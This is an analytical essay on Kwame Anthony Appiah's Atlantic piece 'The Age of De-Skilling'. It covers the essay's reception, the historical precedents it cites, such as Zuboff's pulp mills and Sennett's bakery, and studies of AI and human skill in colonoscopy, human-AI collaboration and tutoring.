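# Kwame Anthony Appiah's essay "The Age of De-Skilling" on AI and human abilities

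## What is the essay, and how was it received?

"The Age of De-Skilling" is an essay by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah about what happens to human abilities when artificial intelligence takes over the work that used to exercise them. The American magazine The Atlantic published it on October 26, 2025, with the subtitle "Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?" Appiah teaches philosophy and law at New York University and has written widely on ethics and identity. Since 2015 he has also answered readers' moral dilemmas as the Ethicist of The New York Times Magazine, in more than 500 columns according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025).

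Kwame Anthony Appiah's *The Age of De-Skilling* (2025) responds to a change in what people fear from AI. The older fear was of a runaway intelligence that would wipe out humanity. Now that chatbots are about as ordinary as Google, Appiah observes, the anxiety has moved "from apocalypse to atrophy". Headlines carry warnings that AI is making people dumber, and teachers in particular say they can see it happening. Appiah thinks the worry is reasonable. Children who ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, to summarize *Twelfth Night* may never learn to struggle through Shakespeare on their own, and aspiring lawyers who rely on Harvey, an AI tool for legal analysis, may never learn to interpret a text as their predecessors did.

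De-skilling is the loss of a human ability, in a person or a whole occupation, because a tool now does the work. Appiah offers no formal definition. He calls de-skilling a "catchall term" for losses of quite different kinds, "some costly, some trivial, some oddly generative". The breadth is useful to him because his opening examples are not strictly losses. A child who never learned to read Shakespeare has no such skill to lose, and Appiah later concedes that you can't become de-skilled if you were never skilled. In such cases, the ability declines across a generation or a profession.

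Belshaw (2026), in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, traces the deskilling thesis to *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, a 1970s book in which the Marxist writer Harry Braverman argued that managers break skilled work into simple tasks to control it and pay less for it. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, AI lets people with little training do the same work as skilled people, which drives wages down, and it may also erode the abilities of those who hand their work to it. Appiah is mostly interested in the second effect, which is the newer sense of the word. He mentions pay only once, in a parenthesis about bakery workers whose labor had grown cheaper, and does not mention Braverman. Belshaw thinks the key issue is who gets to decide that a skill has lost its value. Appiah writes that "surely we have some say" but does not explain who "we"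 are when an employer buys the software.

### The argument in outline

Appiah takes it as settled that people are losing skills to AI. He cites a British study in which younger people used AI more and scored lower on a test of critical thinking, and a study in which doctors who had used an AI system for three months became worse at spotting polyps without it. He asks what kind of loss each case is, because some kinds may be tolerable and a few even welcome.

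Appiah begins by showing that the fear of de-skilling is old. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates retells a myth in which an Egyptian king refuses the gift of writing because it will breed forgetfulness. Appiah grants that the king had a point, since writing did make great feats of memory unnecessary, but it also made law, reliable history and science possible. He sees the same trade-off when navigators gave up the sextant for satellites and engineers gave up the slide rule. Individual skill declined, but overall performance improved. Some of these changes brought greater losses than others. Mill workers and bakers who moved from handling pulp and dough to watching screens lost part of their sense of who they were, even where the product was as good as before.

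Appiah's argument depends mostly on what he calls the cognitive division of labor, the spread of knowledge across many specialists and tools so that no one person holds it all. In a classic example he borrows, nobody knows how to make a pencil, because the job draws on foresters, miners, chemists and others who each know only their own part. If ability already resides in such networks, one person's loss of a skill is only weak evidence that the network has lost anything. On this view, the comparison that matters is between people who use AI and people who don't. A human and an AI system working together on one task, which he calls a centaur, can sometimes do better than either alone.

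But a centaur "goes in circles" if the human half is incompetent, so Appiah discusses teaching at length. Students may start using AI to do their homework before they have become competent. He is hopeful about AI tutors that behave like good coaches, and recalls his first weeks at Cambridge, when a biochemistry tutor responded to "I sort of get it" with more questions until both were sure he understood. He is more pessimistic about the term paper, which trains students to build an argument step by step and for which he has found no good substitute.

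He then sorts the losses into kinds, two of which trouble him. In "erosive" de-skilling, over-reliance on tools weakens basic mental or perceptual abilities without a compensating gain, as with a pilot who supervises an autopilot for thousands of hours and freezes when it fails. In "constitutive" de-skilling, people lose capacities that make us human, such as judgment, imagination and empathy. He expects this loss to happen slowly, showing up as shallower conversation and ready-made phrases. He considers most other forms benign over the long run. Some skills disappear along with the equipment they served, and some were drudgery that few people miss. In other cases, the loss opens an occupation to people it used to shut out, or frees workers to take up more abstract or entirely new skills.

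Appiah concludes that the one skill people must not lose is knowing which skills matter. This is somewhat circular, because knowing what matters is itself a matter of judgment, so constitutive de-skilling would damage the ability people need to detect it. He offers no independent test. The claim that most forms of de-skilling are benign is also weaker than it may sound, because it is about how many kinds of loss are benign, not how serious each kind is. A reader could accept it and still believe that one of the two bad kinds outweighs all the rest.

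### What readers made of it

The essay spread quickly, at least among bloggers and newsletter writers. David Labaree, a historian of education, posted part of its closing passage the day it came out. Just after midnight on October 28, an email newsletter sent its subscribers the full text. The email carried the motto "Interpret the world and change it," a play on Marx, but the public archive has blanked out the sender's name.

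On October 27, the biologist Deric Bownds called the essay "marvelous" in a blog post that reused its title and quoted long extracts (Bownds, 2025). He kept the pencil, the spread of knowledge across networks, the studies in which people work well alongside machines, the new crafts that new tools create, and the last three paragraphs. He left out the mill and the bakery, the polyps, everything on teaching, and both kinds of de-skilling that Appiah fears, so the extracts read as a cheerful essay about collaboration. The one reader who commented took them that way and compared AI to the autopilot, which Appiah's full text uses as a warning. The commenter said that the autopilot could at first only hold an aircraft's altitude and can now land it, though a human still has to determine whether landing is safe.

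Petit Fours' *On deskilling, policy work, and good parties* (2025) gives nearly the opposite impression of the essay. This weekly newsletter, which also covered accessibility research and a Nordic conference on human-computer interaction that week, recommended the piece on November 10. Its writer "really enjoyed" the essay and quoted only the passage on constitutive de-skilling, through to the line about fluency taking the place of understanding. The extract doesn't indicate that Appiah thinks most de-skilling is harmless. Both selections quote the essay fairly. Appiah puts his darkest paragraph directly before his most reassuring ones, so it is easy to quote one without the other.

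The Week, a magazine that digests other publications, was more neutral. Its *‘The worry is far from fanciful’* opened a roundup of opinion pieces with the essay, quoting the shift from apocalypse to atrophy and the remark about a catchall term. These quotations present Appiah's question but not his answer. The culture magazine nss focused on education. Its *What is “de-skilling” and what does it have to do with AI*, which embeds Labaree's post, says The Atlantic had noted that the concerns about education are real, although "virtually no concrete evidence" yet exists. This account of Appiah is half right. He says it is too soon to judge AI's overall effect on learning, but he also says that de-skilling "plainly" exists, and he cites studies for it.

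The strangest response is You on AI's *Kwame Anthony Appiah*, a book in which an AI model simulates his thought, and which its publisher states he neither wrote nor endorsed. The first chapter, "The Philosopher of Both/And", starts from the Atlantic essay, and a companion entry, Orange Pill Wiki's *Appiah's Atlantic Essay on AI*, treats the essay's last line as a guide to the whole book. The entry is unreliable even about the essay. It says Appiah notes that teachers "are beginning to see the rot", when he wrote only that teachers say they are beginning to see it. The book shows that somebody thought the essay worth building on, but it is not evidence of Appiah's views. A better source for those would be his own further essay on AI, which his *Curriculum Vitae* lists as forthcoming in The Futures Review.

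None of these readers argues with Appiah, and any sustained rebuttal has left little trace. The closest is carlolc's blog post *No, AI won't deskill students*, which doesn't mention him. It was written after the University of Chicago announced that it would give all its students and staff access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. carlolc uses "deskill" more narrowly than Appiah does, to mean losing a capacity that people still need. By that definition, calculators deskilled nobody, because the need to do long division by hand disappeared along with the ability. Appiah counts the loss of long division as harmless de-skilling, so this part of the disagreement is about what the word means.

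carlolc's substantive argument is a dilemma. If AI does a task badly, students who rely on it will get bad marks, which gives them a reason to learn the task properly. If AI does it well, they no longer need the skill, and losing it does them no harm. carlolc admits a third case, in which students do need a skill but finish their education without finding this out. carlolc blames this on marking that lets fluent, empty answers pass, an old fault that AI has made harder to ignore. carlolc also rejects the objection that nobody can judge work they could not have produced, because people do so all the time. A good editor can say exactly what is wrong with a novel without being able to write one. Students could learn to judge by assessing AI's work and having a teacher correct their mistakes.

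Appiah could accept much of this. He too expects skill to move from producing work to judging it, and carlolc makes an exception for surgeons and pilots who must cope when equipment fails, much as Appiah does for abilities that somebody has to keep in reserve. But the dilemma is less secure outside a classroom. Its first half depends on someone catching and penalizing bad work, and an office where people spend months approving whatever the system drafts may have no such person. Its second half concerns only whether the task still requires the skill. carlolc sets aside other reasons for valuing skills, such as independence and the pleasure of being good at something, saying the deskilling worry isn't really about them. Appiah's worry about constitutive deskilling is at least partly about them. A commenter on the post made the related objection that a machine that reliably lifts heavy weights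 doesn't remove the benefit of lifting weights yourself, and that writing essays may be the best way to build abilities that have many other uses.

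## What do the earlier technologies show about AI?

Appiah argues from history that most de-skilling is benign, so his argument depends on how good his examples are and how closely they resemble AI. Many AI enthusiasts argue from history too. A writer in The Baffler observes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others like him often cite the printing press, photography and calculators as inventions that unsettled people at first. Appiah is more careful, because he counts what people lost as well as what they gained. But his examples don't all support the same conclusion, and the original accounts of two of the most important, a group of pulp mills and a bakery, are rather different from his.

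### Less skill, better results

The oldest example is writing. The king in Plato's *Phaedrus* fears that it will make people forgetful and that readers will mistake the appearance of understanding for the real thing. Socrates adds that a written text cannot answer a reader's questions or correct a misreading. Appiah reports this fairly but omits Socrates' concession that writing can usefully remind people of what they already know. Including it would have helped his argument, because it makes the danger depend on whether the knowledge was there first, which is close to what he later says about students and AI.

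In writing's favor, Appiah quotes Walter Ong, a scholar of oral and literate cultures, who called writing "a technology that restructures thought." Ong's point is that people who could write things down and compare them could think in ways that had hardly been possible before, which is a stronger claim than that writing stores information better than a bard does.

The other cases in this group are simpler. Early seafarers steered by a detailed reading of the stars, which the sextant replaced before satellites replaced the sextant. Owners of a Ford Model T had to patch tubes and set the ignition timing by ear, and drivers of modern cars do neither. For tools like these, Appiah seems right that performance improved as individual skill declined. The tasks were narrow and success was easy to recognize, because the ship arrived or the sum came out correctly. Even here, some engineers feared that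 people would lose their sense of number, since anyone can press "Cos" on a calculator and get a result without knowing what it means.

The closest precedent to the chatbot is the search engine, and the evidence about its effects is thin. Appiah thinks people panicked too much about Google, but he cites a study in which, in certain circumstances, people remembered where to find a fact rather than the fact itself. The description fits experiments that the psychologist Betsy Sparrow and colleagues published in 2011. When Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social-science experiments in 2018, one of Sparrow's was among those that did not replicate. That experiment tested a different idea, that hard questions make people think of computers, so the failure doesn't refute Appiah's example, but it is a reason not to put much weight on the example.

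### The mill and the bakery

Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist, watched pulp mills in the American South switch to computer control during the 1980s. Operators who had judged pulp by how slick or sticky it felt now sat in air-conditioned rooms and watched numbers. One compared the job to riding a powerful horse while somebody else sat behind and held the reins. Appiah calls the new system faster, cleaner and safer, but says it drained the work of its meaning. He later adds that it gave operators time to prevent problems. One told Zuboff that the job now included simply sitting and thinking.

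Zuboff used the term "reskilling" for the replacement of hands-on skills by abstract, procedural ones. Appiah writes that this happens because technology frees people's time, but in Zuboff's own book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), it happens only if managers make it happen. She argues that information technology can automate work and can also "informate" it, her word for producing a record of the work that people can learn from. To use that record, workers need what she calls intellective skills, a combination of abstraction, explicit inference and procedural reasoning. As long as the technology brings only deskilling, she writes, there is "little probability of developing critical judgment" at the screen.

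Managers often chose automation and neglected learning. Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* collects passages from Zuboff's book that show this. Zuboff found that computers did not make clerks' work more intellectually demanding, because managers and designers had not set out to make it so. She described physical suffering and social isolation among office workers. Some managers feared that the organization would fall apart if they stopped controlling things. At one plant, workers argued that their pay should rise with their new responsibilities. Some stopped doing tasks that were formally theirs, and others ignored the data.

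The mills were only three of the eight workplaces Zuboff studied, according to *I wouldn’t bank on IT* (1988), Management Today's review of her book, and the results there were mixed. Operators at one mill learned to replace their guesses about costs with actual figures. At the most advanced mill, operators lost concentration so badly that they had to write out logs of their work, although they knew the computer made the logs unnecessary. It is also unclear how far these observations apply elsewhere. Burton-Jones examined 186 articles in leading information-systems journals that cited Zuboff, found that only 33 discussed her ideas in any detail, and remarked that nobody had yet tested the theory.

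The bakery fits Appiah's pattern even less well. His source is the sociologist Richard Sennett, who visited the same Boston bakery twice, about 25 years apart. In the 1970s, Greek men there judged by smell and sight when the bread was ready. By the 1990s, their successors worked from a touch screen that showed bread as an icon, and they knew they weren't really bakers. Appiah also describes gains. The old ovens had burned the men's arms and the heavy trays had strained their backs, and the new workforce was a multiethnic mix of men and women, though they were paid less.

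Sennett's account supports all of this. The Greek bakers were proud of their craft but told him they didn't enjoy the work, which was at night and kept them from their families. The foreman in the 1990s, a Black man born in Jamaica, had endured the old bakers' coldness and welcomed the new owners and machines. Appiah also says that the bread was still good, but he leaves out how much of it was wasted. Sennett found the bread excellent if it survived the process, but the machines misjudged the yeast or the color, and every day the workers filled enormous bins with burnt loaves. The old bakers had wasted very little. The machines also broke down fairly often, and the workers couldn't bake by hand when they did. When a dough mixer failed during one of Sennett's visits, everyone waited two hours for the technicians.

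The bakery's performance had got worse in some respects, on an ordinary understanding of baking, so it is not a clear case of better output with a loss of meaning. The business was still profitable, and the company accepted the waste as a cost. The foreman tried to address the problem by offering voluntary classes in breadmaking, but only two workers came, both Vietnamese, and they could barely follow his English. Another worker said he saw no point, since he wasn't going to do this job for the rest of his life. Most people the foreman hired left within two years. Because of the screen, people could get the job without knowing the craft, and the terms of the job gave them little reason to learn it.

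### The piano and the printout

In a middle-class European home of the 19th century, loving music usually meant playing it. A family that wanted to hear Brahms's First Symphony might play it in a piano arrangement for four hands. The gramophone let families hear a full orchestra at home, along with Debussy, Strauss and Sibelius, and their pianos went unused. Appiah says people came to know more music but knew it less deeply, because practicing a piece gives a player an intimate feel for how it fits together.

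Music is a harder case than the sextant because the loss and the gain can't be measured on the same scale. A sextant and a satellite receiver are both used to find a ship's position, and a navigator does this better with the receiver. But someone who has heard a hundred symphonies and someone who has played four know different things about music. It makes little sense to say that overall performance improved unless we have already decided that listening widely is what matters.

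Victor Weisskopf, a physicist at MIT, worried about a different loss. In Appiah's telling, when colleagues showed him printouts from their computer simulations, he told them that the computer understood the answer but he didn't think they did. Sennett tells the same story about students, which makes it a little more worrying. An experienced physicist can check a simulation against an understanding built up before the computer arrived, but a student may have nothing to check it against. In both versions, the answer can be right even though nobody understands it. This seems to me the most useful of the historical comparisons for thinking about chatbots, although chatbots make the problem worse. A printout of numbers looks like something that needs interpreting, whereas a chatbot also supplies the interpretation, in fluent prose, so the reader may not notice that any understanding is missing.

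### Knowledge in networks

Appiah can accept much of this because he doesn't think understanding has to be in one person's head. People have stored their thoughts outside their heads since they cut tallies into bones, and they also rely on each other's memories. In many couples, one person remembers the birthdays and the other knows where the passports are. Knowledge accumulates from one generation to the next and soon becomes too much for anyone to hold, so people specialize, which creates the cognitive division of labor.

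Appiah's best illustration comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who said he could use the word "elm" although he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His "elm" still meant elm because botanists and foresters could identify the tree. Appiah extends the point to knowledge generally. Nobody can make a pencil alone, and Andrew Wiles relied on results that other mathematicians had established when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem. The *Nature* paper on the structure of DNA had two authors, and the papers announcing the Higgs boson had thousands. On this view, AI is a new part of a network that people have long depended on.

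I find this persuasive as a defense of individual ignorance, but less so about de-skilling across a whole profession, because every example depends on somebody who has the skill. Putnam could be vague about elms only because botanists could identify them. Wiles likewise needed other mathematicians, whose checking exposed a serious gap in the proof he announced in 1993. He repaired it with Richard Taylor the following year. A division of labor can work despite a great deal of ignorance, as long as people are ignorant of different things. If botanists, foresters and gardeners all came to identify trees with the same AI system, they might lose the ability together, and it would be hard for anyone to tell when the system was wrong.

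The people who make a pencil's parts don't need to understand each other's work, but something has to coordinate them. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) recall the economist Friedrich Hayek's answer that prices do this. A price reduces many details about production to one usable number, but it leaves out others, such as the harm done by carbon emissions. A network can therefore work well by its own measure and still lose something its members care about, which might easily include skill.

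### Who wants the skill gone?

Harry Braverman argued in 1974 that managers remove skill in order to control labor, a less comfortable explanation of cases like the bakery. Zuboff's summary of his thesis in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* adds that workers became less capable as they had fewer chances to develop skill. Braverman was more pessimistic than an earlier student of automation, who had seen some good in machines because they made work less exhausting.

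Zuboff's history of factory work describes how this could happen in two steps. Under Frederick Taylor's "scientific management," experts with stopwatches first turned what workers knew from experience into explicit rules, and managers then took charge of the rules. Companies build AI models in a somewhat similar way, out of what other people have written. Farrell and colleagues point out that the models depend on libraries, the web and the judgments of tens of thousands of paid raters, while a few companies own the results. They worry that these companies may be able to keep the benefits for themselves.

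Unlike Braverman, Zuboff thinks managers have a real choice. The Los Angeles Times' review of her book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), reports that she expected managers to use computers to watch workers more closely, at least in the short term. The reviewer for Management Today thought even this gave too much weight to managers' attitudes and too little to the need to make a profit. In *The Corrosion of Character*, a review of the book in which Sennett describes the bakery, McCarraher also saw continuity with the past, calling the new capitalism "the same old monster," only larger, faster and colder.

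A serious problem with Braverman's thesis is that it compares later workers only with craftsmen. The American car industry lost many craft jobs, but it also gained a huge number of machine operators, technicians and clerks. They were less skilled than the craftsmen but far more skilled than most of the laborers they replaced. Some scholars conclude that the main trend of the 20th century was toward higher skill. The economist Autor (2024) likewise describes expertise as constantly changing. Typesetting and farriery once paid well, and many of today's best-paid occupations, such as software engineering and oncology, didn't exist until innovations created a need for them.

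Appiah's argument depends more than he allows on why employers adopt a new tool. He writes that spreadsheets freed accountants from adding up columns, so they could spend more time on tax strategy and risk analysis. That requires an employer or client who wants to pay for the extra work. An employer who adopts the tool to reduce the need for skilled people may instead use the time saved to cut jobs or wages.

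### Is AI one more tool?

Even if every historical case had turned out well, AI might be different. Most earlier tools took over a narrow skill and left people the larger task it served, as when engineers used calculators for arithmetic but still designed the bridge themselves. In 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which means they do much of the planning and checking as well as the typing. As AI takes on more of the larger task, it is less obvious what higher-level work people should move to. Appiah answers that they will judge and direct the machine's work, and that new crafts will appear which we can't yet name, as microscopy did after the microscope. He may be right, but a person still had to look through the microscope and report what they saw, whereas AI may learn some of the new crafts before many people do.

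*A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), which The Atlantic published two months before Appiah's essay, distinguishes automation tools from collaboration tools. Automation tools, like a car's automatic transmission, do a job without the user's help. Collaboration tools multiply the abilities of people who already have the relevant expertise. A stethoscope, for example, is useless to someone who doesn't know what to listen for. The sextant was also a collaboration tool, so sailors who adopted it gave up one skill and had to learn another. A chatbot can be either kind, depending on how people use it. A historian can use it to find holes in an argument, and a student can have it write the whole essay. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) starts from the same intuition that tools differ. Using a pocket calculator seems fine, but something seems wrong with relying on a language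 model to write one's first academic essay.

Appiah acknowledges some differences between AI and earlier technologies. Socrates complained that writing could not answer questions or adjust to the person asking, and Appiah notes that language models do both. Google was easy to think of as an extension of memory, he says, whereas a language model feels to many people "more like a stand-in for the mind itself." Near the end he concedes that "the speed and intimacy of the exchange" are new. He doesn't consider how this affects his historical pattern, and I think it affects it a fair amount. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared five years later. Speed matters because when a change takes generations, people who have the old skill live alongside people who don't, and they can notice what is being lost. Intimacy matters because a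 tool that helps to frame the question is involved in the judgment someone would need to decide whether to use it.

Farrell and colleagues, a group of social and computer scientists, make the best case for continuity between AI and earlier technologies. They argue that large models are a new cultural and social technology, comparable to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, rather than intelligent agents. Such technologies let people use information that others have accumulated and reorganize it on a large scale. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on the work of millions of earlier letter writers. Appiah similarly calls generative AI "a statistical condensation of human knowledge."

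Part of the comparison has dated quickly. In March 2025 Farrell and colleagues wrote that language models were no more like agents than library card catalogs were, which is hard to maintain about systems that work through a day's programming on their own. But a technology can act and still be cultural, and the rest of the comparison doesn't depend on AI being passive. The comparison is also less reassuring than it first appears. Farrell and colleagues say that cultural technologies work only because individual people can form new ideas and revise them in light of evidence. If reliance on AI weakened those abilities, it would damage the source that the models draw on. They also point out that adapting to print and markets took long, deliberate effort, as people developed editing, peer review, libel law and deposit insurance to limit the harm.

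## Does the evidence on AI and skill support the essay?

History can only suggest what AI might do to people's abilities. Appiah also cites seven recent studies that tried to measure it, most of them in a sentence or two and without naming the authors. The studies are less clear-cut than his summaries, and research published since his essay supports some of his claims better than his examples do.

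### Six points and twenty percent

His most detailed case is colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tracked this rate at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system for marking suspicious spots on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the system arrived and 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, the six-point drop that Appiah reports. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

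The doctors' performance fell within the first three months of using AI, while they were still using it on other days, and not after three months, as Appiah writes. Such a fast decline in people with an average of almost 28 years' experience is a reason to look for other causes. On January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study, Poland suspended its national screening program, and the centers used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first.

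Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a fall in detection rates. But they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so the cause may have been busier doctors looking faster. Rates also fell furthest at the two centers where they were highest initially, which can happen by chance when a measurement starts unusually high. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), saw several reasons not to blame AI alone.

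Appiah contrasts this loss with a study of 24,000 patients in which AI raised detection by roughly 20 percent. His description fits *Use of artificial intelligence improves colonoscopy performance in adenoma detection* (Makar, Abdelmalak and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 28 randomized trials with 23,861 participants. The 20 percent gain is relative to the detection rate without AI, whereas the Polish doctors' loss of six percentage points is an absolute change. In relative terms, their unaided rate fell by 21 percent, so the loss and the gain are about the same size.

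Suppose, for illustration, that doctors find adenomas in 30 percent of examinations before AI arrives. With AI, the rate rises by a fifth, to 36 percent, but their rate without it falls six points, to 24 percent. If *p* is the share of examinations in which AI is available, the overall detection rate in percent is 36*p* + 24(1 − *p*), or 24 + 12*p*. This exceeds the original 30 percent only if *p* is more than one half. Appiah calls the partnership "plainly beneficial" even if individual doctors become "fractionally less sharp", but in this example patients gain overall only if AI is available in most examinations.

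The actual Polish figures are less favorable than the example. Doctors using the AI system found adenomas in 25.3 percent of 734 examinations, compared with 28.4 percent before the system was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant. At those rates, even using AI in every examination would have left the centers below their original detection rate.

Budzyń and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Randomized trials compare examinations with AI to examinations without it, and the doctors in the second group may also be using AI at other times. If that has made them worse at working without it, the comparison overstates the AI's benefit. In the example, a 20 percent improvement on 24 is 28.8, still less than 30. Appiah compares the situation to seat belts, which make people drive a little more recklessly but not enough to cancel the benefit. One confounded study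 can't show that the benefit in colonoscopy disappears, but it means that the 20 percent gain can't simply be weighed against the six-point drop.

It is also unclear how much either figure matters to patients. Makar and colleagues found that most of the additional adenomas were tiny, that there was no significant difference in advanced ones, and that doctors using AI removed harmless tissue more often. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per unaided examination also hardly changed. A larger analysis, summarized in *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, found a small rise in advanced growths with AI, from 11.5 to 12.7 percent. However, current clinical guidance neither recommends routine use nor advises against it.

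Breast screening would have been a better example for Appiah. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the work of reading scans by 44 percent. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support, which suggests that the extra detections didn't come with more missed cancers. The trial didn't measure deaths or how well the radiologists could read scans on their own afterwards.

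### Does the ability come back?

Two newer studies of colonoscopy looked for a loss of unaided skill, and neither found one. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimeters. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterward, so AI did not noticeably help them or leave them worse. The plausible range for any lasting effect on them did not include a drop as large as the Polish estimate, though that range was not adjusted for differences between patients.

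The seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9 percent of examinations before AI was introduced, 39.5 percent with it, and 36.3 percent after it was removed. The gain that remained after removal almost disappeared when the analysis adjusted for which doctor had performed each examination. These results offer some reassurance that AI did not erode the trainees' skills, but less that it did not hinder their learning. The trainees had gained well over a year of experience by then, and there was no comparison group of trainees who had never used AI, so we can't tell whether they would have improved more without it. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The effect on learning matters because beginners seem to gain most from the tool. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomized trial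 at centers that already performed well, found no significant overall rise in the detection rate but found a benefit for junior doctors.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were using AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The harm may therefore be temporary. If so, it looks more like a lapse of attention than a lost ability, since a doctor who has forgotten how to spot a polyp shouldn't recover just because the software is gone. Budzyń's group also suspected that doctors had become less motivated and less focused.

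This explanation doesn't cover the second study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers' hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors there also worked with and without it during the same period. Over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving. However, the study took place at a single center, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the result, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

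Together, these studies weaken Appiah's evidence that de-skilling "plainly" exists, at least in the case he treats most fully. But they help his larger argument, because a partnership between doctor and machine is easier to defend if the doctor doesn't lose ability by relying on it.

### When two heads are worse than one

Appiah's test of collaboration is whether people do better with AI than without it. His main experimental example comes from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), in which people classified birds and tried to spot fake hotel reviews. He mentions two kinds of wrens and two kinds of woodpeckers, but the bird task used ten classes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives the accuracy figures. The table also includes a medical trial from Sánchez's review. Physicians in that trial worked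 through written cases with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer systems have long surpassed.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |

Appiah reports the direction of the first two results correctly. But he treats the hotel reviews as a failed collaboration because people overruled the AI too often. By his own test the collaboration succeeded, since people with AI beat people without it by 14 points. They did worse than the AI working alone, but he had said that this comparison wasn't the issue.

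Vaccaro and colleagues distinguish augmentation, in which a person with AI does better than a person alone, from synergy, in which the pair does better than either could separately. They pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. They found substantial augmentation, at 0.64, but synergy was negative, at −0.23, so on average the stronger of the two did better alone than the pair did together. Thomas Malone, a co-author, told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be quite a bit better.

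The results behind the average support Appiah's reading of the bird task. Adding AI helped when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but adding people hurt when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, competence matters even more to collaboration than Appiah says, because someone who loses skill also loses some of the ability to use AI well. The pattern also means that the advantage of working together may not last as AI improves. The AI in the bird task was right 73 percent of the time, and with a system that was right 95 percent of the time, the same people might well have made the result worse.

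The same team has since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies, with only small checks by humans. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people without it (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and the results varied a great deal. Still, even with more capable AI, the average human-AI pair does not beat both the person and the AI working alone. These results strengthen Appiah's claim that AI helps people perform better, but weaken the suggestion that a human and an AI are generally best together.

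This is a problem for the centaur as a defense of human skill, because an employer who learns that the AI does better alone has a reason to remove the person, and then nobody practices the skill. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, which is roughly the role of checker that Appiah expects people to take. One possible answer is to divide the work instead. In the newer analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments might explain this. They also say that their figures don't show how collaboration affects learning or keeping a skill. An afternoon's experiment can show that people perform well with AI, but not what happens to them over several years.

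### Learning with a machine

Appiah begins his discussion of AI's effect on thinking in general with the British survey. His account matches Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025), which covered 666 people and found that those who used AI more tended to score lower on critical thinking. This correlation can't show that anyone's critical thinking declined. People who find reasoning difficult may turn to AI more often, and younger people may differ from older ones in many other ways. Supporting the lesson Appiah draws, "Use it or lose it", would require measuring the same people before and after they began using AI.

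The best evidence on learning comes from randomized trials, and Appiah is right to give weight to the one at Harvard. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues had 194 physics students take one lesson in class and another with a custom-built AI tutor. Students learned more with the tutor, and usually in less time. But they were tested right after each lesson, and by the end of term students can forget much of what they had just understood.

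Appiah mentions the Turkish study only in a parenthesis, saying that it found no real gains from a tutor bot. He leaves out its more worrying finding, which was about an ordinary chatbot. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand high-school students either an ordinary chatbot, a tutor version that offered hints written with teachers' help, or neither. Both bots greatly improved performance on practice problems. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had had neither bot, while students who had used the tutor version did about as well as those who had had neither. Appiah doesn't use this result to support his fear that students will skip the work of becoming competent or his view that a bot should behave like a coach, though it supports both.

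Trials from 2026 give Appiah's hopes for AI tutors mixed support. In Sierra Leone, students who used Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks under a teacher's direction gained 0.26 standard deviations in math, more than they would usually learn in a year, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026). The stronger students benefited most. Google was testing its own product. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low (August 2026), found small gains from Khan Academy's online lessons in 18 Tennessee middle schools, with or without an AI tutor. Students rarely opened the tutor when they had it.

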